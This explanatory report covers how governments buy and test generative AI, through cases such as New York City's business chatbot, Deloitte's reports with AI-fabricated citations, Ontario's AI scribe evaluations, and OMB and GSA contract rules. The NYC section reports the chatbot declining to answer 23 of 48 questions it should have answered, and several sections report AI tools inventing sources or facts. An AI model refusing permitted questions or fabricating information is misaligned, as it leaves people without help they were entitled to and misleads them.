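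Independent testers are most useful when officials or vendors have reasons to hide bad news, but they cannot make anyone act on it. Gartner warned Canada's government about Phoenix two weeks before the launch, and the government launched it anyway. Testers also cannot decide what a correct answer is when the agency's own policy is unclear. For the benefits assistant, caseworkers would first have to agree on the answers. The outside testers could then write new questions and keep them from the vendor.

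### Buying in smaller pieces

Acceptance tests come so late that by the time a large system fails one, the agency may have spent most of its budget and have no alternative ready. Modular contracting makes the first real test happen earlier.

The Clinger-Cohen Act of 1996 made modular contracting federal policy. Under the regulation that implements the act, the FAR's *39.103 Modular contracting*, agencies should use this approach for major information technology systems as far as practicable and may use it for smaller ones. Each piece must perform its main functions without depending on a later piece. Agencies should aim to award a contract within 180 days of asking for offers and to schedule deliveries within 18 months. Contracts must not oblige the government to buy further pieces.

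CMS split the work on HealthCare.gov among contractors, but that was not modular contracting in this sense, because applicants could not enrol until the data hub and the main system worked together.

The overhauled text keeps the policy and the two time limits, but the comparison in Schwabe's *Part 39—Acquisition of Information Technology* (2025) indicates that it omits the sentence protecting the government from having to buy more. Part 39 was among the first proposed rules, which the SBA Office of Advocacy listed for comment by July 2026. An agency can and should put that protection in its own contract, whatever the final rule contains.

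The most practical guidance came from 18F, a team of software specialists that GSA set up in 2014 and closed in March 2025. Its guide, *De-risking Government Technology* (2020), advises agencies to pay for a small development team's time, up to a ceiling, instead of specifying a whole system in advance. The contract sets out objectives, and an official called the product owner decides what the team should build next. The team delivers working software every couple of weeks, and the agency can stop if the work is poor.

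Paying for time would be dangerous without a way to judge the work, so the guide includes a short surveillance plan. For each deliverable, the plan gives a standard, an acceptable level of quality and a method of checking. Its main measures include these:

| Deliverable | Acceptable level | How the agency checks |
|---|---|---|
| Tested code | Automated tests cover at least 90% of the code | Automated tests and manual review |
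| Accessibility for people with disabilities | No errors against a published standard | Automated scan and manual tests |
| Deployment | The software builds with a single command | Automated tests and manual review |
| Security | No medium or high-level vulnerabilities | Scanning tools, with an explanation of any false alarms |

A vendor can't easily dispute whether a scan found errors, and officials can repeat the checks every two weeks. By contrast, staff had trouble finding CMS's surveillance plan for HealthCare.gov.

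A benefits assistant could pass every check in this table and still give applicants wrong answers. The plan is for custom software whose code the agency can examine, but buyers of a hosted assistant usually see little of it. They can keep the four-part format and replace the contents. For example, one line might set a maximum failure rate for answers about student eligibility and have caseworkers grade a random sample each month.

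### Do smaller pieces produce better results?

The evidence for the idea is weaker than its popularity suggests. The 18F guide cites a figure from the Standish Group, a research firm, that only 13% of large government software projects succeed. Standish counts a project as successful if it finishes on time, on budget and with a satisfactory result. *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures* (Eveleens and Verhoef, 2010) objects that this largely measures how well managers forecast. A project that delivers something valuable but runs slightly over budget doesn't count as a success, though it could have if the team had padded the budget.

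Even accurate figures would not show that dividing a project improves it, because small projects are often easier. Suppose simple projects succeed 80% of the time and hard ones 20%, whatever the size of the contract. If three-quarters of small contracts are for simple projects but only a quarter of large ones are, small contracts will succeed 65% of the time and large ones 35%. The 30-percentage-point gap would come entirely from the choice of projects. Capable agencies may also be more likely to buy in pieces, which would make the benefit look even larger.

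A good comparison would need similar projects bought in both ways, but agencies rarely buy the same system twice. Evidence on how many agencies follow the policy can't replace that comparison. GAO reported in 2016 that federal agencies planned to deliver usable functions every six months in 64% of their active software projects, but this doesn't show whether users got better software.

The case that modular contracting limits losses is stronger, because it rests on simple arithmetic. An agency that splits a $10 million system into five equal awards and stops after a failed first piece has spent $2 million. Splitting the work limits losses only if the first piece tests something difficult. If the vendor starts with the login page and leaves the eligibility rules until the end, the agency will have spent most of its money before it learns whether the system works.

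Buying in smaller pieces also adds work, because someone has to make the pieces work together and every award takes time. Senior leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) told GAO that a contract under the FAR can take two years to award. At that pace, five competitions in a row would take a decade, so agencies normally need one contract with optional stages, or several vendors approved in advance.

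### Maven

The Department of Defense bought AI in small stages for its Maven programme, which uses machine learning to find potential targets in satellite and other imagery for people to assess. It initially funded the programme without well-defined or documented requirements for what the AI had to achieve, because it wanted new capabilities as quickly as possible.

The programme planned its work weekly and delivered in 90-day cycles, much as 18F recommended. This gave officials many chances to inspect the software, but they told GAO that they could not hold vendors accountable for the weekly deliverables because the contracts lacked clear requirements.

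Maven officials began awarding relatively small contracts to several AI vendors and trying their products before committing to larger purchases. They also made the AI requirements in follow-on contracts more specific, and they have been adding metrics and standards for model performance so they can compare deliveries with what users need.

This is useful evidence about how contracts fail, because the officials were describing weaknesses in their own programme, but it is poor evidence that the new approach works. GAO relied mainly on interviews and documents, and gave no before-and-after accuracy figures. Its 13 cases were not a representative sample, and it concluded that it was too soon to tell which ways of buying AI would succeed. Maven also analyses images, so testers can compare its output with objects that experts have labelled, whereas free-text answers are harder to grade.

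### Which assumptions generative AI breaks

An ordinary acceptance test is designed for a fixed version, but the vendor of a hosted assistant may not control changes to the model. The agency can ask for a fixed version during the test and advance notice of later changes. It then needs to decide whether to accept each significant change, though it may have to repeat only part of the test.

The defect list depends on repeatable output. When the eligibility calculator passes case 2 after a repair, the testers can be fairly confident that the fault is gone. But suppose the assistant answers a question about students correctly 80% of the time, and the testers see a wrong answer. If they ask again, it has an 80% chance of passing even if the vendor has done nothing. It would still answer correctly five times in a row 33% of the time, and ten times in a row 11% of the time. Testers should therefore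 close a defect only after many attempts with varied wording. They should also rerun the whole test, because an instruction that corrects one answer can change others.

Traceability depends on a complete list of requirements, which an agency cannot write for an assistant that takes any question. The agency therefore has to use statistical sampling to check much of what it used to check with a traceability table. The table is still worth keeping for rules the agency can list, such as never asking for a bank password.

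Modular contracting transfers better to generative AI because it never depended on knowing everything in advance. The benefits agency could award the assistant in stages. In the first, caseworkers would use it internally and check each answer. In the second, it would answer a limited set of questions from the public, and in the third it would cover everything. Each stage would have its own pass criteria, and the agency could stop after any stage. The first stage should include complicated households.

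Working trials matter more for generative AI than for most software, because buyers can learn little from a product description about how the system will perform. Trials can also be fairly cheap, since vendors already have products that agencies can try. GSA tests several vendors' models for reliability before awarding multi-year contracts for USAi, its shared platform for federal agencies. It repeats the tests over time, partly to see whether new versions are worth their often much higher prices.

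The right to leave is also more valuable in a market that changes this quickly. A senior GSA official compared today's AI vendors to the search engines of the early 2000s and warned agencies against committing to the next AltaVista. VA used that freedom after trying a tool that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicide risk. It retired the tool in January 2023, before it entered production, because officials decided that it did not improve on existing methods enough to justify the extra cost.

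However, VA officials did not document what they had learned, even though the department had several other AI purchases related to suicide prevention. An agency that leaves a vendor should at least keep its test questions, the graded answers and its reasons for stopping, so it can test the next vendor the same way.

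## What has gone wrong when governments used generative AI?

The Maven, FEMA and VA cases above come from GAO's April 2026 review of 13 AI purchases at four agencies. The auditors read 44 contracts and agreements awarded between September 2018 and February 2025, and interviewed the officials who worked on them. They chose the purchases for variety, so the findings cannot be generalised to all federal AI buying. Only four of the 13 involve generative AI: FEMA's tool for drafting disaster plans, an Air Force chatbot, the chatbot in GSA's maintenance software and GSA's USAi platform. The rest include software that matches faces at airports or helps detect seizures.

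Officials at all five agencies that GAO interviewed, including the Department of Commerce, reported trouble in the same six areas: finding technical experts, securing rights over data and intellectual property, slow contracting, defining requirements, testing, and predicting costs. GAO started with problems that most of the agencies had raised and then asked the rest about them, so the agreement is a little less striking than it sounds.

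A shortage of experts can weaken a purchase before anyone signs a contract. VA officials buying software to help assess benefit claims struggled to set good criteria for comparing bids because they lacked technical expertise. FEMA could not make the vendor test its drafting tool after awarding the contract. GAO describes no contractual definition of an error for that tool or for the chatbot that GSA never requested, and it does not report how often either was wrong.

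The four agencies also did not require staff to record what they learned. FEMA officials noticed that another tool, which assessed storm and flood damage from aerial images, had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling. They told the vendor but kept no record for colleagues who might use the same contract elsewhere. All four agencies agreed to require such records, but GAO still listed its recommendations as open in July 2026.

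### New York City's business chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot in autumn 2023 to answer business owners' questions about city rules. It ran on Microsoft's AI service, and the city promised "trusted information" from more than 2,000 of its web pages. In 2024 reporters from two newsrooms, The Markup and THE CITY, asked it questions that a shopkeeper or landlord might ask. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) and later coverage give these examples:

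| Question | Chatbot's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Can a business take a cut of its workers' tips? | Yes | No |
| Can a shop refuse cash? | Yes | No, since 2020 |
| Can a landlord turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers? | Yes | No, except in rare cases |

The city kept the chatbot online and added a warning not to use its responses as legal or professional advice. When reporters then asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it answered yes. The warning may have made some users more careful, but it did not improve the chatbot's accuracy.

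New York City's chatbot was still giving inconsistent answers in 2025, according to the Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025). Auditors asked whether a restaurant could leave its rubbish five feet from the property line. The chatbot replied that it had no information, then gave a detailed answer when they repeated the question. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the response. The city's own report for August 2025 recorded no inconsistent responses. Reports based on live traffic can easily miss this problem because few users ask the same question twice.

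The technology office told the auditors that the chatbot was more than 95% accurate. Using the office's data for August 2025, the auditors calculated a rate between 84.8% and 92.7%. The office had divided the number of accurate answers by the number of recorded prompts, which gave a higher rate than dividing by the number of questions asked. For example, if people ask 100 questions, 90 are recorded, and 86 answers are accurate, the accuracy rate is 96% using recorded prompts and 86% using questions asked. For the hypothetical benefits assistant, which receives 100,000 questions a month, the gap between 95% and 84.8% would be 10,200 questions a month.

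The auditors and the office also disagreed about user feedback. People asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, but only 70 gave a thumbs up or thumbs down, and 50 of those ratings were negative. The auditors concluded that 71% of those who left a rating were dissatisfied. The office preferred to divide the negative ratings by all the answers given, which produced about 2.25%. Neither number is a failure rate, because annoyed users may be more likely to leave a rating than those who believe a wrong answer.

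Even a numerical standard was open to dispute. City policy requires simple transactions to take less than three seconds on average, but the chat feature took more than 24 seconds to load in the office's own tests. The office replied that this was a complex transaction, with a limit of 30 seconds. A contract therefore has to specify both the limits and the actions each one applies to.

The comptroller describes no contract term that defined a wrong answer. The comptroller's office had its own definition of a hallucination, which covered false or fabricated answers and any answer based on material outside two city websites, but did not count unnecessary refusals as errors. Yet when the office analysed 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered, it found that the chatbot had not answered 23 about government services.

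Reporters exposed the illegal advice by asking the chatbot ordinary questions, as the city could have done before launch. The city said it had tested the chatbot, but the one-page summary of its 2023 test was too vague for the auditors to tell whether the testers had looked for inaccurate or inconsistent answers. Officials also had no plans to move the chatbot out of beta testing, the trial stage before a full release, and the public used it for more than two years without the city ever declaring it good enough.

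New York City's new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and proposed removing it to save money. The city had taken it down by 4 February, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). Its foundations had reportedly cost nearly $600,000 to build.

### Deloitte's reports

An agency can receive AI errors without buying an AI system. In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system that supports its rules for jobseekers on benefits. The review cost A$440,000, according to the Associated Press's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors* (2025).

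Deloitte delivered its final report on 4 July 2025. The report cited two nonexistent books, attributing both to a real legal scholar, and gave a real article the wrong title. It also quoted a federal judge, citing paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that had no such paragraphs.

In a letter that the Australian Department of Finance later released, Deloitte explained how the errors arose. The employment department had agreed to let Deloitte use an LLM to analyse computer code. Near the end of the project, Deloitte's staff also used generative AI to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. Deloitte said its staff reviewed the output but missed some of the errors. Six weeks later, the firm's chief executive apologised and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte (2025)).

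The Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had checked the footnotes before delivery. Emails it released show that on 1 July an official sent Deloitte a list of 12 formatting problems, nine about broken links and three about page numbers. This check could not catch an invented book that had no link. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, was the first to spot the fabrications, according to Accounting Times' *Deloitte AI debacle underscores need for government contract transparency* (2025). The department and Deloitte learned of them on 22 August, when a journalist from the *Australian Financial Review* asked about the citations.

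The department then had each citation checked and marked as accurate or in need of review. Some problems were small, such as a wrong date for a newspaper article, but some sources were impossible to find. A research contract could set a limit for minor citation errors and allow no fabricated sources, because counting every faulty citation equally would treat a wrong date as seriously as an invented judgment.

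The contract apparently had no such definition. In a letter released by the Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, a senior official wrote that the final payment depended on the report meeting "professional quality standards". She asked for that payment back, and Deloitte refunded A$97,587, about 22% of the price. "Professional quality standards" is as vague as "sufficiently robust" in the HealthCare.gov contract, but it was enough here because Deloitte admitted the errors and nobody could defend a citation to a nonexistent book. It would be much less useful in a dispute over whether 3% or 5% of a chatbot's answers were wrong.

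Deloitte said that the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations. This is plausible for the analysis of the code, which did not depend on the citations. But readers use citations to check an argument, and the official warned Deloitte that the errors could undermine the credibility of the whole review.

The two sides also disagreed about whether Deloitte had told the employment department what caused the errors. Deloitte told the finance department that it had. The employment department replied that Deloitte had apologised for the errors but had never said that AI caused them. Deloitte's agreement had a category called a "Significant Event", and Deloitte said it did not believe the errors had a serious enough effect to qualify. If a reporting duty depends on how serious an event is, the vendor has an incentive to call it minor.

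A similar case emerged in Canada in November 2025, when a news outlet reported false citations in a C$1.6 million health workforce study that Deloitte Canada had written for Newfoundland and Labrador. The 2023 contract did not mention AI. Deloitte said it had used AI for a small number of citations. The province changed its contract templates ten days after the news broke, according to The Independent's *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed* (2026). The Canadian Press' *Newfoundland and Labrador overhauls procurement after report errors thought to be AI* (2026) reports that bidders must now state whether they intend to use AI, and that the province can audit that use. Australia's new templates go further by requiring firms permitted to use AI to check its output and keep detailed records, according to the Australian Department of Finance.

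The benefits agency could have this problem if it hired a consultant to summarise its policy manual for the assistant. If the consultant used an LLM and the summary included an invented rule, the assistant could repeat that rule and cite the summary correctly. A test that compared answers only with the summary would count the invented rule as accurate, so graders should check at least some answers against the original law or manual.

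### Medical note-taking tools in Ontario

In Ontario, evaluators found errors in AI scribes before the government approved the products, but the scoring rules gave those errors little weight. AI scribes record a medical consultation and draft the doctor's notes. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, created a list of approved vendors, in force since April 2025, from which health-care providers could buy. Providers could also buy from other vendors.

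Supply Ontario gave each bidder the same two simulated consultations, and medical professionals assessed the notes their systems produced. The notes from all 20 vendors later approved contained at least one kind of inaccuracy, according to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026). Twelve systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine fabricated information, such as a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned. Seventeen left out key details about the patient's mental health in at least one test, and six did so in both.

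Accuracy was worth only 20 of the 530 available points, or 4%. Having a presence in Ontario was worth 30%. These are some of the scores:

| Criterion | Maximum points | Average among approved vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Data privacy and legal controls | 120 | 83 |
| System security | 63 | 45 |
| Accuracy of medical notes | 20 | 12 |

A vendor needed 371 points in total but had no minimum on any single criterion. An approved vendor with the average score of 405 could have lost all 12 of its accuracy points and still passed with 393. The auditor recommended giving accuracy more weight and setting a separate minimum for it. More weight would help, but without the minimum, a vendor could still make up for poor notes with strong scores elsewhere.

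The test was also weak because vendors produced the notes on their own premises and signed a statement that they had not edited them. The auditor pointed out that they could have processed each recording several times. If a scribe produces a clean note half the time, a vendor that makes three attempts has an 88% chance of getting at least one clean note. The auditor recommended live demonstrations, which would make repeated attempts harder. A live demonstration can still mislead, as HealthCare.gov shows, so the evaluators should choose the recordings and keep them secret until the session.

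Supply Ontario also relied heavily on vendors' own statements about security and privacy. Eleven of the 20 approved vendors submitted no independent security report or certificate. A group of doctors who use AI scribes argued in *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons* (Healthy Debate, 2026) that this reliance on unverified claims was a more important finding than the hallucinations.

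Will Falk, a consultant who has written about AI in Canadian health care, objected that the audit evaluated products from 2024 and did not cover current use. He told Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) that the industry had long known about hallucinations and that "every serious deployment" assumes a clinician will review the notes. Ontario's procurement minister also stressed that humans remain part of the process (CP24, 2026).

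Falk is right that the error counts are poor evidence about today's scribes, but they are still good evidence about the selection process, which would have given accuracy the same small weight no matter how good the products were. Review by doctors is a safeguard, but Ontario did not require doctors to confirm in the software that they had checked a note. Some errors are also hard to spot on review. A doctor may notice a wrong drug but overlook a missing remark about depression, because nothing in the note shows that it was left out.

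The audit describes a criterion for scoring accuracy, but it doesn't describe any definition of an unacceptable error in the vendors' contracts. Without such a definition, a clinic that buys from the list may struggle to reject a scribe that makes the same mistakes the evaluators saw. Clinics may also assume that approval means the notes are accurate.

The auditor also found that Ontario's public servants mostly used generative AI that the government had never bought. Microsoft Copilot Chat was the only generative AI website approved for them, but it accounted for 6% of their use of such sites between April and August 2025, while other popular sites accounted for 94%. The ministry says that Copilot has since reached about 23,000 users a month. Contract terms on accuracy or incident reporting don't cover other products that staff use, so an agency also has to make the approved tool useful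 enough that people choose it.

### Evidence that generative AI can work

These cases cannot show how often governments' generative AI fails, because reporters are more likely to cover a chatbot that recommends breaking the law than one that states the minimum wage correctly. Even New York's chatbot answered most questions accurately by August 2025, according to the auditors' recalculation, which still relied on the city's own grading.

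GAO presents USAi as an example of an agency dealing with common purchasing problems. GSA tested models before award, reused contract terms that had worked before, and chose to pay by use because it expected most employees to use the service lightly. GAO gives no accuracy scores or results for users, so the example shows careful buying but doesn't yet show that the service is reliable.

The randomised trial with caseworkers, mentioned at the start, is stronger evidence that accurate chatbots can help. Random assignment makes it unlikely that better caseworkers choosing to use the chatbot explains the result. However, a caseworker may catch mistakes that an applicant would miss, so the result supports starting with an internal assistant more than putting one on a public website.

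Ontario's test also shows that buyers could choose between products that performed differently. Eight of the 20 approved scribes did not record the wrong drug, and 11 did not fabricate information. Two recordings are too few to rank the products reliably, but the differences were large enough to justify a longer test of the best performers before approving any.

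## What do current rules and standard clauses require of vendors?

The audits of New York City's chatbot and Ontario's AI scribes describe no contract term that defined an unacceptable error. Since April 2025, the US government has issued three memoranda and a standard contract clause for federal AI purchases. These rules make it easier for an agency to test what it buys, but the agency must still decide how many wrong answers to accept.

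The memoranda come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies' spending and management. They bind federal agencies, and a vendor usually has to follow them only where officials have written them into its contract. A state benefits agency does not have to follow them, but it can copy the useful parts.

### Testing for high-impact uses

The first memorandum, M-25-21, covers how agencies use AI, whether they buy it or build it. Its strictest rules apply to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is the main basis for a decision or action that significantly affects, for example, someone's rights, safety or access to government services. Before using such a system, an agency must test it in realistic conditions and assess its likely impact. It must then monitor the system, train the staff who operate it, and give people a way to appeal.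 An agency that cannot examine the model itself may test it by sending it questions and checking the answers. Most buyers of a hosted LLM would have to test it this way.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive these practices in particular cases. Even when the practices apply, the memorandum doesn't set a minimum test score. An agency could test a system carefully, find that 10% of its answers are wrong, and still decide that the benefits justify launching it.

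An assistant that only explains food assistance rules probably does not count as high-impact, because it does not decide anyone's case. It could count as high-impact if caseworkers began to base decisions mainly on its answers. Before buying, federal agencies have to identify reasonably foreseeable high-impact uses and, when practicable, tell bidders about them. Bidders need to know because vendors of high-impact systems have to supply more documentation, which affects their prices.

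### What a federal AI contract must contain

OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), known as M-25-22, sets the rules for buying AI. It applies to contracts that agencies put out for offers from about the end of September 2025, and to older contracts that they extend. It does not cover AI embedded in a common commercial product, such as a word processor that corrects spelling. The benefits assistant would not qualify for that exception, because AI is its main purpose and the agency has customised it.

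Some provisions bind agencies and others only advise them:

| Subject | What agencies must do | What OMB only advises or encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before award | Test the systems on offer as far as practicable | Consider a test environment on the agency's own network |
| Testing after award | Include terms that let the agency monitor and evaluate the system regularly | Set the interval to suit the programme, such as every three or six months |
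| Test data | Use data that the agency has defined when it evaluates the system independently | Keep that data from the vendor and make it resemble real use |
| Performance standards | No requirement | Make the vendor monitor performance and correct unacceptable behaviour |
| New versions | No requirement | Make each version meet the standard before release, or restore the old one |
| Payment | No requirement | Tie incentives to measured performance |

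The terms that would penalize a vendor for a bad test result are all optional, so an agency could follow every binding rule and still sign a contract under which no failure rate, however high, is a breach.

There is a reasonable case for leaving them optional, because no single failure rate would suit all federal purchases. A 3% rate might be acceptable in a tool that suggests titles for internal memos but dangerous in one that summarises drug allergies. However, OMB could have required every agency to choose its own figure. Without that requirement, the agencies with the fewest technical experts are the most likely to accept the vendor's standard terms, and GAO found that experts were scarce at all the agencies it interviewed.

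The binding rules on testing require vendors to give agencies the access and time to complete an independent evaluation. An agency may let the vendor run the tests instead, but it must monitor them closely and, if practicable, obtain results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce. The unsupervised vendor tests that Supply Ontario accepted would probably not meet that rule. Contracts must also describe how the vendor tests its system, and they must not stop officials from sharing the results within the agency.

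OMB also strongly encourages performance-based buying, in which the agency describes the result it wants and leaves the method to the vendor. Officials measure the result under a surveillance plan and can tie part of the payment to that result. They first have to check that the measure matches what the agency cares about. If the benefits agency paid a bonus for short conversations, for instance, the vendor could earn it by having the assistant leave out exceptions.

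### Documents and feedback for LLMs

The third memorandum, M-26-04, issued in December 2025, covers only LLMs. It implements the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires agencies to buy only LLMs that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. According to Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025), agencies must require vendors to supply enough information to judge whether a product complies. The basic package consists of the vendor's acceptable-use policy, a summary of the model or system and its limits, guidance for users, and a way for users to report bad outputs.

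Truth-seeking overlaps with accuracy, since an assistant that invents an income limit is not truthful. But a developer's summary of its model cannot cover how the assistant performs with the agency's manual and search component. An agency can easily verify the feedback channel but may find it hard to learn much from it, as happened with New York's chatbot, which received few ratings.

### How GSA's clause changed

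Federal agencies buy much of their software through GSA's Schedule, so a clause that GSA adds to those contracts can reach many vendors at once. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (March 2026), GSA's first attempt at an AI clause, would have gone into every GSA solicitation and contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities".

That draft was mostly about data and control. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) describes an irrevocable licence for the government to use a contractor's AI for "any lawful" purpose, and a ban on refusing requests because of the vendor's discretionary policies. The ban could have made some systems less reliable, because it might have covered policies that can prevent severe errors, such as one against giving individual legal advice. Contractors would also have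 had to report security incidents within 72 hours, with daily updates, and give advance notice of material changes, according to JD Supra's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI*.

After industry objected, GSA left the clause out of the next two Schedule updates, according to the consultancy Federal Schedules' *GSA MAS Refresh 32* (2026). GSA published a second draft on 17 June and took comments until 3 August. This version covered only LLMs that process government data, and the law firm Alston & Bird notes that it exempted LLM features incidental to the product. Crowell & Moring found several new protections for contractors, including one for trade secrets and a requirement that the government give written notice and a chance to fix problems before terminating for cause. However, the June draft was stricter on the Unbiased AI Principles. Pullin and colleagues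 point out that it required contractors to "ensure" compliance, while the March draft required only commercial efforts.

GSA announced the final version of the clause, 552.239-7001, on 28 September, according to the law firm Covington's blog, *Inside Government Contracts*. It issued the clause as a class deviation through memo RGO-2026-01. GSA's contracting officers could use it at once and had to use it in new contracts from 19 October. Formal rulemaking, with another round of comments, will follow.

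| Subject | March 2026 draft | June 2026 draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any contract for AI capabilities | LLMs that process government data, unless incidental to the purchase | Purchases in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data |
| Truthfulness and neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow the Unbiased AI Principles | "Ensure" compliance with them | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
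| Suspension | Allowed | Allowed until the vendor fixes performance problems | Allowed at any time |
| Vendor's share of decommissioning costs | Government could pursue the costs | Capped | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

Contracting officers can choose whether to add the clause to existing contracts. GSA planned to add it to the Schedule through an update called Refresh 34, which *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* lists for 6 November 2026. An agency that orders from the Schedule should check that the vendor's contract contains the clause, since the vendor may have signed before the update.

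### Accuracy under the final clause

The central sentence on accuracy closely follows the executive order's definition of truth-seeking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes it as requiring the contractor to use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the LLM to answer factual questions and to "prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity". Because the requirement is about the vendor's effort, it is hard to enforce against a bad result. Suppose the benefits assistant gives 10,000 wrong answers a month, 10% of its total. The integrator could show that it chose a leading model, tested it and corrected reported errors, which would be a good argument that it had complied.

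Under the same sentence, the contractor also "must acknowledge uncertainty" where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. This second "must" is arguably not limited by "reasonable efforts", which would make this the firmer duty. It is also fairly easy to test. The benefits agency could ask the assistant 50 questions that the agency's manual does not settle and count how often it states that the answer is unclear.

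Wiley, FedScoop and a technology blog describe deadlines in hours and days and a cap on costs in the final clause, but none mentions a maximum failure rate or any other numerical standard of accuracy. The agency has to add one to its own order.

This gap also affects vendors' standard terms. The clause overrides any conflicting terms of service, including those users accept by clicking a button. But a statement that the vendor does not guarantee accurate answers may not conflict with a duty to make reasonable efforts, so it could still apply unless the agency writes a stricter requirement.

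### Testing, notice and suspension

The government reserves the right to run automated assessments of the LLM for truthfulness, bias, safety and "other factors determined by the Government". *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) adds that the government may run its benchmarks on the system as configured for its users, and that the contractor must make best efforts to provide the tools for doing so. The benefits agency could therefore test the whole assistant, including its document search and instructions, and not just the model behind it. The agency should state that caseworkers may also grade the answers, because a vendor might argue that a right to "automated" assessments doesn't cover manual grading.

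Two notice periods deal with different problems:

- **Seven calendar days** for a material change that degrades performance or truthfulness, increases bias, or weakens safety guardrails. The contractor has to explain the change and its purpose, how it evaluated the change, and the harm it found.
- **72 hours** for a material violation of the clause itself, such as giving a firm access to government data that it does not need for the contract.

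The seven days start when the contractor identifies the change. Suppose the integrator updates the assistant on 1 June, notices on 10 June that answers have become worse, and reports it on 17 June. By then the updated assistant has answered more than 50,000 questions. A contractor that rarely tests may not identify a change for months, and until then it owes no notice. The word "degrades" also needs a baseline. If the contract records a failure rate of 3% at acceptance, a later rate of 6% is worse, but without that record the two sides could argue about whether anything has changed. A wrong answer does not by itself trigger the 72-hour duty, because the contractor has not promised that every answer will be right.

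The right to suspend is much stronger because the government can stop using the LLM "at any time", without first proving a breach. The benefits agency could take the assistant offline on the day it learned of a severe error. The right to suspend may not include a right to stop paying, so the order should state whether payments continue during a suspension.

Decommissioning costs are the costs of removing a system. The executive order on "woke AI" told agencies to charge these costs to a vendor if they terminate its contract because it violated the Unbiased AI Principles and didn't correct the problem. GSA capped the vendor's share at 25% of the value of the affected order when it terminates for cause. On a $400,000 order, the vendor would owe at most $100,000, even if removing its assistant cost $150,000. The cap makes the risk easier for small vendors to price. It also gives an agency a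 reason to plan how to remove the system cheaply, because the agency may have to pay everything above the cap.

### Replacement models, records and deletion

Before a contractor discontinues or replaces a model, it must make reasonable efforts to offer the old and new models side by side. The agency should get at least 30 days to evaluate a major version and 15 for a minor one. If another firm controls the model's retirement, the contractor only has to pass on the notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it becomes available.

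In a current example from Zava, the AI company Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire one of its Claude models on 30 November. An integrator that took the full five business days to notify its customers would have told them by 7 October, leaving 54 days to test a replacement. That is enough time for an agency that has its test questions and graders ready, but tight for one that must first write the questions.

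The clause also requires the contractor to summarise the system's intermediate actions, the models it used and the sources it retrieved, to the extent that the system performs and records these steps. If the benefits assistant gave someone last year's income limit, this summary could show whether the search found an old document or the model misread a current one. According to the clause, the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning", which limits its use for explaining the model's behaviour. An official can still use it to check which document the search returned.

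When the contract ends, the vendor must permanently delete government data and custom work, including fine-tuned models, search indexes and backups, unless the government directs otherwise in writing. Before the deletion, the agency should save any records it would need to make a claim over a hidden defect.

### What vendors and civil-liberties groups wanted

GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer. BSA, a software industry association, wanted to limit the duties on bias to "commercially reasonable efforts", partly because the developer and the government customer both influence what an LLM produces. GSA largely agreed, and softened the duty of truthfulness as well as the duty of neutrality. Agencies probably lost little from this change, because a vendor cannot "ensure" that an LLM never states a falsehood. Every vendor would break such a promise daily, and officials would have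 too much discretion over whom to punish.

BSA also asked the government to use widely available evaluation methods instead of undisclosed standards of its own. GSA kept the right to choose what it assesses. Vendors have a fair complaint if they can lose a contract under a scoring rule they have never seen. However, if they see the questions in advance, they can tune the system to answer those questions without improving its other answers. The agency can address both concerns by disclosing the grading rules and the mix of topics and keeping the questions secret.

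ACT (2026), a technology trade group, asked for a defined period to correct problems before any termination, less absolute wording on "material change", and duties scaled to the amount and sensitivity of the data. GSA adopted some of the reasoning behind the last request, and whether the clause flows down to a subcontractor now depends partly on whether that subcontractor handles government data, as the chip maker Nvidia had also proposed. The prime contractor remains responsible under the clause but must make only "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors.

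*Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other firms objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI. GSA responded by exempting fully open models from the flow-down of rules on foreign control. The exemption covers models whose developers publish their code and training data as well as their parameters, but not open-weight models. An agency that wants to run an open-weight model to control when the version changes may therefore need more checks on where the model came from.

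The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Center for Democracy & Technology and two other groups jointly criticised the Unbiased AI Principles. GSA removed most of the language about the principles, but contractors must still provide related documents and test methods on request. Corynne McSherry, the foundation's legal director, supports testing for bias but worries about the government's right to test for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase she said "could mean very different things to different people". *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) also quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of the center, who thinks an administration could still pressure vendors by stretching the duty of "reasonable efforts", though it has less room to do so than before.

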